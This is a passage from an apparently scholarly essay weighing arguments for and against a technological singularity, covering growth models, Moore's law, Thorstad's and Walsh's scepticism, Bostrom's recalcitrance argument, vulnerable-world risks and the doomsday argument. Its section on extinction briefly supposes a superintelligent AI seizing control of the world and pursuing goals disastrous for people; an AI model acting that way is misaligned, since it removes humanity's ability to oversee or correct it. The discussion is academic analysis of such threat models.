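| Three times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | infinite |

If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the researchers' added speed exactly offsets the added work. Computing power then doubles every two years indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the amount of research needed grows faster than that, progress slows even though AI systems do all the work.

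The same change removes the infinity from Solomonoff's full model. His right-hand equation becomes *d* ln *x*/*dt* = *Ac*/*x*, and *c* and *x* grow exponentially in the long run. With *R* = 0.1, they eventually double in slightly less than five and a half years. After 11 years, when the original model reaches infinity, the community is slightly less than four times its starting size.

More recent work expresses the same threshold in terms of the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, progress accelerates if and only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much effort as the last.

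The model also assumes that a researcher who thinks twice as fast gets twice as much done. Walsh objects that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. This shows that speed isn't always enough, but a speed explosion begins with AI systems that can already do the research, so speed could still help them. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff said he might have underestimated the benefit. He argued that a machine with the capacity of many human brains would outdo that many separate scientists, because its parts could share everything they knew. Experiments are more of a problem, since faster thinking may not shorten them. Ord shows that singular growth is impossible unless the time for each pass through the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

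### Why a late singularity could be more abrupt

Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck in AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. If he was right, the singularity would come later than Moravec and Kurzweil expected. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) argued that it might also be more sudden. The paper examined the claim that cheap hardware would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and that the software would follow within about two more decades.

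Sandberg (2010) argues in *Why early singularities are softer* that if hardware is the bottleneck, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a large project can afford enough computing power. The project would then have little left over to run more copies, so the AI workforce could at first grow only as fast as computers improve. People would have some time to see what was happening.

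If software is the bottleneck for human-level AI, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time the ideas are found, there will be far more hardware than one human-level AI needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would let researchers run many copies at once, or much faster ones. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is good enough to run it, the money that would once have run one copy could run about 1,000. If the software arrives 40 years after, the same money could run about a million.

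Sandberg suspected software was the real limit. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He thought some steps had to happen one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. He concluded that it is hard to argue consistently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

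This conclusion depends on the software arriving suddenly. If researchers found it a piece at a time, and each piece was useful, companies would use their spare hardware along the way and little would be left at the end. There could also be an overhang if hardware were the bottleneck. If training an AI takes far more computing than running it, the machines that trained the first human-level system could immediately run many copies of it.

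The argument still gives sceptics about AI a reason to worry. A delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to other causes of extinction, and the singularity that follows might be more dangerous. Sandberg warned that an abrupt singularity would find most societies unprepared, leave little time to make the machines docile, and tempt developers to neglect safety to be first. He considered slowing Moore's law as a precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to.

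### Does the argument depend on the computing trend?

Solomonoff's version clearly depends on the falling price of computers. His loop starts when 10,000 machines cost no more than the world will pay, and further price falls drive it afterwards. If prices stopped falling at the starting point, each year's spending of $10 million would add only a tenth of a human research community, and after 11 years the total would have roughly doubled. Showing that he misread the price trend would therefore refute his forecast.

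Good's version doesn't depend on cheaper chips, since a machine can be a better designer for other reasons. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law would continue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a software intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems improve only the software and run it on existing hardware. This differs from Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited singularity, in which software is what holds AI back before the singularity. Chalmers appeals to fast hardware to explain why the later steps would come quickly, but he can rely on the speed advantage that electronic circuits already have over neurons.

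Without the trend, though, the argument gives no date. Good still has to assume that AI gets better at finding improvements in AI at least as fast as those improvements get harder to find. This doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It doesn't follow from a century of falling computer prices either, because people could have kept prices falling by putting more and more effort into each improvement.

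## The argument that the computing trend was misread

Almost none of Kurzweil's critics deny that computers got much faster for a long time. Some think he misread the shape of the curve or drew it through hand-picked points. These objections cast doubt on the dates he predicted but not on Good's argument, which used no charts. Other critics raise doubts that also apply to Good's argument, denying that faster computers become correspondingly more intelligent or that intelligent machines could easily improve themselves.

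### Exponentials and S-curves

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2011) argues that every exponential describing a real process of growth is the early part of a logistic curve. He considered this the simplest objection.

In a longer paper, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he worked out how long the two curves stay together. A logistic curve has the formula

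$$X(t)=\frac{M}{1+e^{-a(t-t_0)}}$$

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint and *a* sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly the exponential *Me*^(*a*(*t*−*t*₀)). When the logistic has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − *p*) times as high. That makes it 11% higher at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% higher at 13% of the ceiling, and twice as high at the halfway point. Modis thinks most people would agree that the curves are different once the gap reaches 15%.

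Suppose that something starts at about 1 and at first doubles every two years:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 14 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 28 | 16,384 | 942 | 16,120 |
| 40 | about 1,049,000 | 999 | about 512,000 |

In year 12 the three columns are within 7% of each other, too close to tell apart with rough historical data. Yet the quantity with the lower ceiling has about four doublings left, while the one with the higher ceiling has about 14. So Kurzweil can't infer from a long run of exponential growth that the ceiling is far away, and Modis can't infer that it is near.

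Modis tries to get around this with what Kurzweil calls the knee of the curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. He points out that an exponential has no knee, because it is straight on a logarithmic chart, and on an ordinary chart the bend moves whenever you change the vertical scale. He therefore defines the knee as the point when growth begins to affect society seriously, which he says can't happen much before a process reaches a tenth of its ceiling. He compares this to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat until it reaches about a tenth of its full height. From his examples he concludes that a process at its knee can grow at most about 14 times larger.

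Transistor counts don't fit this rule. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is one doubling every two years. At that pace, the best chips in 2002 had about a thousandth as many transistors as those in 2022. Computers were already changing society in 2002, so their effects became serious at a thousandth of the ceiling or less.

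Modis's own forecast for chips has done badly too. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to grow no more than about eightfold before levelling off by the late 2020s, and he drew the curve on a chart that stops at 10 billion. Thorstad's figure for 2022 is eleven times the top of that chart. (The two men may have counted different kinds of chip, so the comparison is rough.)

Modis's treatment of world population best shows the trouble with fitting S-curves to early data. His logistic curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, but the one he fits to the whole period since the time of Christ reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He puts the error at up to 75% either way. Extrapolating without a ceiling can be worse. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model in which population growth was hyperbolic and would have become infinite by 2026.

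Kurzweil answers the general charge by saying that new S-curves replace old ones and that the final ceiling lies beyond the singularity. Modis replies that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He claims to be able to tell how far along the larger curve is, because in his scheme the small curves are longest in its middle and get shorter towards its end. By his reckoning, a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to can conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes the same quickening as a sign of acceleration. Modis's reading follows only if the large curve is logistic, which is what they disagree about.

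### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also used a chart called *Countdown to Singularity*, which plots major events in biological and technological evolution by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, questioned whether such trends can predict anything, or whether people are drawing a line through arbitrarily chosen points.

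In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that Kurzweil's chart would have looked much the same whenever it was drawn. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years short of the present, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, it put the singularity at the present day. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

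Recent events are easier to remember and seem bigger, so a historian might list one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 10 years ago and one from last year. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years. On a chart like Kurzweil's, they make a straight line that heads for the historian's own lifetime, even if nothing has sped up.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that you can project a straight line on such a chart only if the dates are on an ordinary scale and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one. He is right about that, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's charts of computation per dollar, which do have dates on an ordinary scale. But he also conceded that the history chart is not a forecast, saying its only purpose was to show that change had accelerated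 in the past.

The trend depends on who picks the events. To show that he hadn't chosen them to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted milestones from 15 other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and again got roughly a straight line. This is a good answer to the charge that he cheated, but it is weaker as evidence of acceleration, because the compilers were looking back from about the same date as he was and probably had the same bias towards recent events.

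Modis drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* recounts that he combined milestones from 13 sources, including himself, fitted a logistic curve, and estimated that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. He also calculated that if the pattern were exponential, 2025 would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Few people would say that 2025 brought that many, even with its advances in AI.

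The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technical progress has already slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% over those years. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thinks that, apart from computers and reproductive medicine, he has seen much less change. Modis, also a sceptic, disagrees. He believes the baby-boom generation, which includes Nordmann, will have witnessed more change than any generation before or after it.

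A commenter on Nordmann's article began with the same suspicion and tried to list the important changes of his own lifetime. The list, which included pacemakers and satellite navigation, grew so long that he changed his mind. His better point was that past acceleration would support the singularity idea but isn't necessary for it. Good's argument, for example, doesn't depend on it.

Nordmann is more persuasive when he criticizes extending Moore's law to other fields, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. Twentyfold growth every four years would have given more than a million bits a minute by then. Nordmann says the forecast ignored the real obstacle, the intense concentration it took to send each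 bit.

### How good is Moore's law?

Moore's evidence in 1965 was thin. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, he plotted five points. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, goes further and says that the law "never was valid", partly because people kept changing what it meant:

- In 1965 Moore was counting components on the chip with the lowest cost per component.
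- In 1975 he counted components on the most complex chip anyone could make.
- In the 1980s people began to speak of transistors doubling every 18 months.
- In the 1990s the law became a claim about the power of microprocessors, and then about the computing power available at a fixed cost.

With so many versions to choose from, a defender could usually find one that fitted the data. Tuomi also found that the arithmetic in Moore's 1975 review favoured his 1965 forecast of 65,000 components. By 1975 chips had become 20 times larger and their components 32 times denser, which accounts for only 640 components. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". But his example chip held only 16,384 bits, and Intel's first 64-kilobit device didn't come out until 1979.

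Tuomi thinks the chip industry also benefited from unusual economic conditions. For decades it could sell whatever it learned to make, almost regardless of what users needed. Moore's original argument also ignored the cost of designing chips and building factories. A trend that depends on such economic conditions may end when they do, long before engineers reach any physical limit.

Still, "never valid" is too strong for the version of Moore's law that most people now quote. Thorstad's figures for 1972 and 2022 imply a doubling time of almost exactly two years. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* gives a doubling time of 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002 for the number of transistors that fit in a given area.

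Tuomi's criticism of the doubling time is more damaging to Kurzweil's forecasts. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's paper, says the data suggest a doubling time closer to three years for most versions of Moore's law, and that this matters a great deal for forecasts like Kurzweil's. With a three-year doubling time, a $1,000 computer would match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity in 2075 instead of 2028. However, Kurzweil's own later figures imply a doubling time of about 16 months.

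In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for his dates beyond a "vague mantra" of exponential growth, and asked why he had not chosen 5 years or 50. The complaint is fair to the forecast Myers was attacking, that scientists would understand the basic principles of the brain within two decades, which Kurzweil had also put about twenty years away in 2006. His hardware forecasts, however, rest on a calculation that anyone can check, so the complaint is unfair to them. The date of the singularity depends partly on the hardware trend and partly on a judgement, so the complaint applies to it only in part.

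### Growth without an explosion

Even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, the effects may not be dramatic. In his second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten puts the growth at 60% a year and the total improvement at about ten billionfold. Life has changed, but gradually, and happiness has not risen in proportion. People value computing as a means to other things, such as health, and each doubling of computing power brings a smaller gain in those things.

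Kurzweil has replied to this argument. He told Kelly that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, he said, it grew from 10 million to 80 million, and although the curve looked the same, this growth changed the world.

His example shows that the importance of growth depends on something outside the curve, in this case the number of people who might go online. It also shows how soon such growth can reach a limit, since after 80 million machines, fewer than seven more doublings would provide one for every person alive. For AI, the relevant comparison is with human ability, and a chart of computing power can't show when machines will surpass it unless we know how their ability depends on computing power.

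Felten turns this into an objection to Good. Suppose a machine's success at improving itself depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, so that a machine a thousand times as intelligent improves itself only a few times as fast. Intelligence after time *T* is then roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds this plausible from studying how much more computers can achieve with more resources, though he doesn't claim to know it. He says believers in the singularity have to explain why machine design doesn't work this way.

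### From speed to intelligence

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection to Kurzweil: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who never thought hardware would be sufficient. Pinker also recalled the domed cities and jet packs that people expected when he was a child, but those failed predictions are very weak evidence about AI.

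Walsh accepts much more than Pinker does. In 2016 he predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and he objects only to the idea that it would then make itself ever more intelligent. He thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. A program that learns to recognize speech doesn't also learn to improve its learning algorithm. Deep learning is the method behind most recent advances in AI, and up to 2016 every improvement to it had come from people's hard work. People, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

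Walsh's point is a serious objection to the assumption that human-level AI would quickly surpass people. It gives a reason to think that the machine Good defined, one better than any person at every intellectual activity, could arrive long after machines that merely equal people at most tasks. It doesn't defeat Good's argument, because improving learning algorithms is one of the activities at which his machine would, by definition, be better than any person.

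He also sees no reason why runaway growth in intelligence should begin at the human level, which is one stretch of a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. The machine that starts it might have to be far above that level. Kelly has a similar worry. A chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, he says, but it can't make a mind smarter than its own. Humans might be able to make only a mind equal to their own, or they might make a smarter one that couldn't make another smarter than itself. If so, Good's chain would never start, or would stop after one step.

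Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article that Walsh quotes that progress would run into a "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow the understanding of human thought. Such a slowdown could delay Kurzweil's timetable, which relied on studying the brain, and Good's first machine, since Good thought its designers would have to understand thought much better. But Walsh also reports that the recent gains in speech and image recognition came largely from bigger networks and more data. If people can build AI without first understanding the mind, they avoid much of this slowdown.

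Walsh's remaining arguments concern limits. The speed of light limits any machine. Some problems grow harder so quickly with size that even exponential improvement can't keep up, and no ordinary computer can solve an undecidable problem. Intelligence itself might also have a limit, like the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. These arguments apply to every version of the singularity, but they don't establish how high the limits are. Walsh admits there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit on intelligence, but he also sees little reason to think it is far above them.

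### Thorstad's case

Thorstad develops the sceptical argument most fully. He is willing to assume that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. By most accounts, that means machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as the average person, or what Chalmers calls AI++.

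Because few things grow that fast for that long, he says, the claim starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. One reader disputes this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, citing research suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. That lowers the burden of proof a little. But as Christiano granted to Felten, growth since 1950 has been only roughly exponential, so the pattern has not held for the past 75 years.

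Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. Thorstad answered that fast growth that soon stops would resemble the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the smartest beings and lose control of their future. On that view, a break requires far less growth, so Thorstad's argument against growth by a factor of thousands has less force.

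Thorstad's main reason for expecting growth to slow is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s American drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they got fewer than one. Moore's law, too, lasted only because companies put far more research into it. Thorstad says clever machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the shortage of easy ideas rather than from the researchers' abilities.

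The first reader on the forum accepts that each improvement may be harder than the last, but replies that the supply of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. As in Solomonoff's model, the outcome depends on which grows faster. We can't determine that from Thorstad's drug figures, because drug research didn't produce its own researchers.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast, however much the nine-tenths improves. In general, when a fraction *f* of the work can speed up without limit,

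$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

so the limit is 100 times when *f* is 99%. Mining materials and building factories are examples of work that AI may not be able to hurry much. This is a strong argument against growth to infinity, or anything like it. It is weaker against a singularity of the sort Kurzweil describes, since a century of research in one year would be extraordinary, and for that it would be enough to speed up 99% of the work.

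Chips also face physical and financial limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that crowded circuits are hard to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Kurzweil agrees that this kind of chip will reach its limits, but expects another kind to replace it. Better software could also keep Good's loop going for a while.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Thompson and colleagues (2022) surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in all five, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many people to find implausible.

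The 33-million figure is a good argument against treating hardware as a measure of intelligence. The survey is less decisive, because a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. For example, a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks his opponents for a better measure on which machines improve exponentially, and when he wrote, he thought nobody had produced one.

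### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence that more intelligent designers make proportionately better machines was the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer.

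Chalmers can avoid the second problem by talking only about skill at design, but then the example doesn't fit. As Thorstad says, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Bostrom's argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is more detailed. He writes

$$\text{rate of growth in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design work put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the work each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

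The results depend almost entirely on that assumption. The table starts at the point when an AI system contributes as much design work as its human builders. The builders' contribution stays constant, the system's contribution grows with its intelligence, and growth starts at the same speed in every row.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
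| Falls in proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | about 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The times for the first doubling are so similar that people living through it might not know which row they were in.

To support his choice, Bostrom says that the capacity of computer systems has doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad replies that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Thorstad is clearly right on this point, and without this evidence Bostrom has no good reason to prefer the top row.

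Thorstad finds Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance even weaker. Bostrom argues that the first computer copy of a human brain would probably be easy to improve for a time, and that AI systems would get better with more hardware or by reading the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts this but sees no evidence that the gains would continue for long enough. He says humanity already has the library's contents and has made only limited progress with them, although no single person has read them all. Bostrom also suggests that one clever idea in software might produce superintelligence in a single leap, which Thorstad says merely restates the hope it is supposed to support.

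### What it would mean for extinction

Thorstad thinks doubts about the singularity should also reduce fear of AI. He attributes the best-known argument that AI could end humanity to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that argument, one system becomes superintelligent so quickly that it dominates the world before anyone can respond, and then pursues goals that are disastrous for people. If intelligence grows slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and governments have time to react. A less powerful system might not be able to kill everyone even if it tried. If the danger is far off, safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for the systems that eventually matter, and later generations may be better placed to deal with it.

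Some writers have argued that the danger is real without assuming a singularity. Thorstad welcomes the attempt but thinks they have yet to show how abilities such as hacking, persuasion and access to weapons would together cause human extinction.

If he is right, the deaths that become less likely are mostly those a singularity would cause, and these don't count as extinction before a singularity.

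## The argument that extinction comes first

Some writers expect humanity to die out before a singularity because the means of mass destruction keep getting cheaper. Others base this expectation on the number of people who have already lived, or on astronomers' failure to find intelligent life beyond Earth, rather than on any particular weapon.

### Destruction gets cheaper

In 1998 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil and came to think Kurzweil's predictions might come true. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that the technologies Kurzweil looked forward to could end the human race.

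Joy wrote that a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and closely guarded knowledge, and explodes only once. An engineered germ or a microscopic robot could copy itself, and might be made without rare materials or a large factory. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His examples were a man-made plague and "gray goo", a swarm of self-copying machines, perhaps released by a laboratory accident, that consumes the living world.

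The hazard rate rises with the number of people who can make a weapon that could kill everyone. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in ten million would use such a weapon in any given year. If 1,000 people can make it, the hazard rate is 1 in 10,000 per year. If a million people can, it is nearly 10%, and humanity would more likely than not be extinct within seven years.

Only part of what Joy feared would count as extinction before a singularity. He also feared that intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030, might displace people as superior species displace their rivals. Extinction of this kind would probably come during or after a singularity.

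Joy's other dangers also depended on the computing trend. Until 1999 he expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010. Then he heard about progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, and concluded that computers could keep improving for another 30 years and that nanotechnology was much closer than he had thought. So anyone who thinks Kurzweil misread the trend can't simply adopt Joy's timetable. Joy also thought the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but it hasn't happened.

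Brown and Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. Their example is a good reason to distrust forecasts of how fast a technology will spread, but it is weak evidence against an apocalypse, because nobody would have survived to cite it if the pessimists had been right.

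Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and he took hope from the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. If such agreements work, the hazard rate does not have to rise as fast as knowledge spreads.

In one of the most quoted estimates, the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilization no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 (*Our Final Century*, 2003, published in America as *Our Final Hour*). His estimate covers more than extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and wrecked the way of life of the rest could also count as the end of our present civilization.

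Rees also bet money that by 2020 a single act of bioterror or laboratory error would cause a million casualties. Whether he was right depends on where Covid-19 came from, which scientists still dispute. A million is about one in 8,000 people alive, so even a clear win would have been weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

### Black balls

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) generalizes the worry. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

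Bostrom gives an example of a possible black ball by imagining that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, some glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and a ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder about the reason. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but Bostrom expects that people would have blown up many cities anyway, and he calls this the optimistic version. Nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make, so humanity avoided this outcome by luck.

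His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake.
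- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Someone could accept all of this and still think extinction unlikely, because Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He mentions a stronger version of his hypothesis about existential catastrophe but doesn't adopt it. The hypothesis also sets no date, so a singularity could come before the black ball, or be the black ball. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

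Bostrom argues that constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, would be the only general protection against some black balls. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that black balls exist but disputes that state surveillance would help. If the essay is right about surveillance, a black ball would be even harder to survive than Bostrom supposes.

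The argument from easy destruction has a gap, because it must show that the weapons will mature before the machines, and general technological acceleration brings both closer. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as products of the same accelerating progress. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024) likewise treats artificial superintelligence as one case of a wider problem, that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it.

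The best reason to expect the weapons before a singularity comes from Joy's remark about nanotechnology that destructive uses are far easier to create than constructive ones. A plague, for example, has to do only one thing well. But a weapon that kills most people is also much easier to make than one that kills everyone, and only the second would make extinction come first.

### Futures in which the singularity fails

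In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) supposed, for the sake of argument, that the singularity had failed to occur because nobody learned to write software good enough for the hardware. He still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring catastrophe.

In this future, large automation projects collapse, and customers stop wanting faster chips because they can't use them. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without ever reaching a physical barrier. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what became of the singularity. (In 2026 demand for advanced chips is still rising, so this chain of events has not begun.)

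Slower progress would have some comforts, such as time to catch up on missed discoveries. But war and environmental damage would still threaten humanity, and Vinge thought its chances of surviving the century might get worse. He worried most about a return to mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters the others by being able to destroy them. He believed people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when countries could have fired tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without a political decision. He called a return to that situation, combined with environmental stress, "a very plausible civilization killer".

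Vinge saw two main possibilities if humanity survived. In the Golden Age, the population shrinks peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible. He said the worst of its disasters could probably kill everyone, though most of them don't.

Vinge didn't claim to know how bad these dangers are. He was sceptical of early claims about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, but he admitted that the effects of an all-out nuclear war were very uncertain.

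According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, his main concern was that humanity is running only one experiment, on one planet. He wanted self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth, which would protect humanity from most of the disasters he described and make extinction less likely even if the singularity never came.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed an argument for early extinction that requires no knowledge of weapons or diseases. They treat your place in the order of human births like the number on a raffle ticket drawn from a box. If the box holds either 10 tickets or 10,000 and you draw number 7, you should suspect that it holds 10, because the chance of drawing that number is one in 10 from the small box and one in 10,000 from the large one.

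Demographers estimate that there have been about 117 billion births so far. Suppose that the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you start out giving the smaller total a 10% chance. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, you had one chance in 200 billion of having your particular place under the smaller total, and one in 200 trillion under the larger. The smaller total makes your place 1,000 times as likely, so by Bayes' rule

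$$P(\text{200 billion}) = \frac{0.1\times 1000}{0.1\times 1000+0.9\times 1}\approx 0.99$$

The argument has turned a 10% suspicion into near certainty. Leslie cautioned that it can only revise risk estimates people already have, not produce one by itself. Joy reports that Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and substantially higher if one accepts Carter's reasoning.

Even so, the argument places extinction well after this century. If 200 billion people are ever born, 83 billion births remain, which would take about 640 years at the present rate of about 130 million a year. Humanity would then end around 2660, six centuries after Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

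The argument does matter for this century if you already thought humanity might end by 2100, when about 127 billion people will have been born. The table adds that possibility. It assumes that births continue at the present rate, and its starting percentages are again only illustrative.

| Humanity ends | Total births | Chance before the argument | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 2100 | 127 billion | 1% | 15% |
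| about 2660 | 200 billion | 9% | 84% |
| in about 1.5 million years | 200 trillion | 90% | 0.8% |

The argument raises the probability of extinction by 2100 fifteenfold, almost entirely because it makes a very long future very unlikely. It barely helps to choose between extinction in 2100 and in 2660, because the total number of people ever born would be similar, at 127 billion and 200 billion.

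The 15% also covers every cause of extinction. The total number of births would be the same whether a runaway machine or a plague killed everyone in 2045. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument should therefore take all early extinctions more seriously, including those a singularity would cause, but can't infer from it whether extinction or a singularity would come first.

### Gott's version

In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of the argument that doesn't require a starting guess about the total number of human births. If your place among all births is random, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. In that case, the total is less than 20 times the number of births so far. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same limit.

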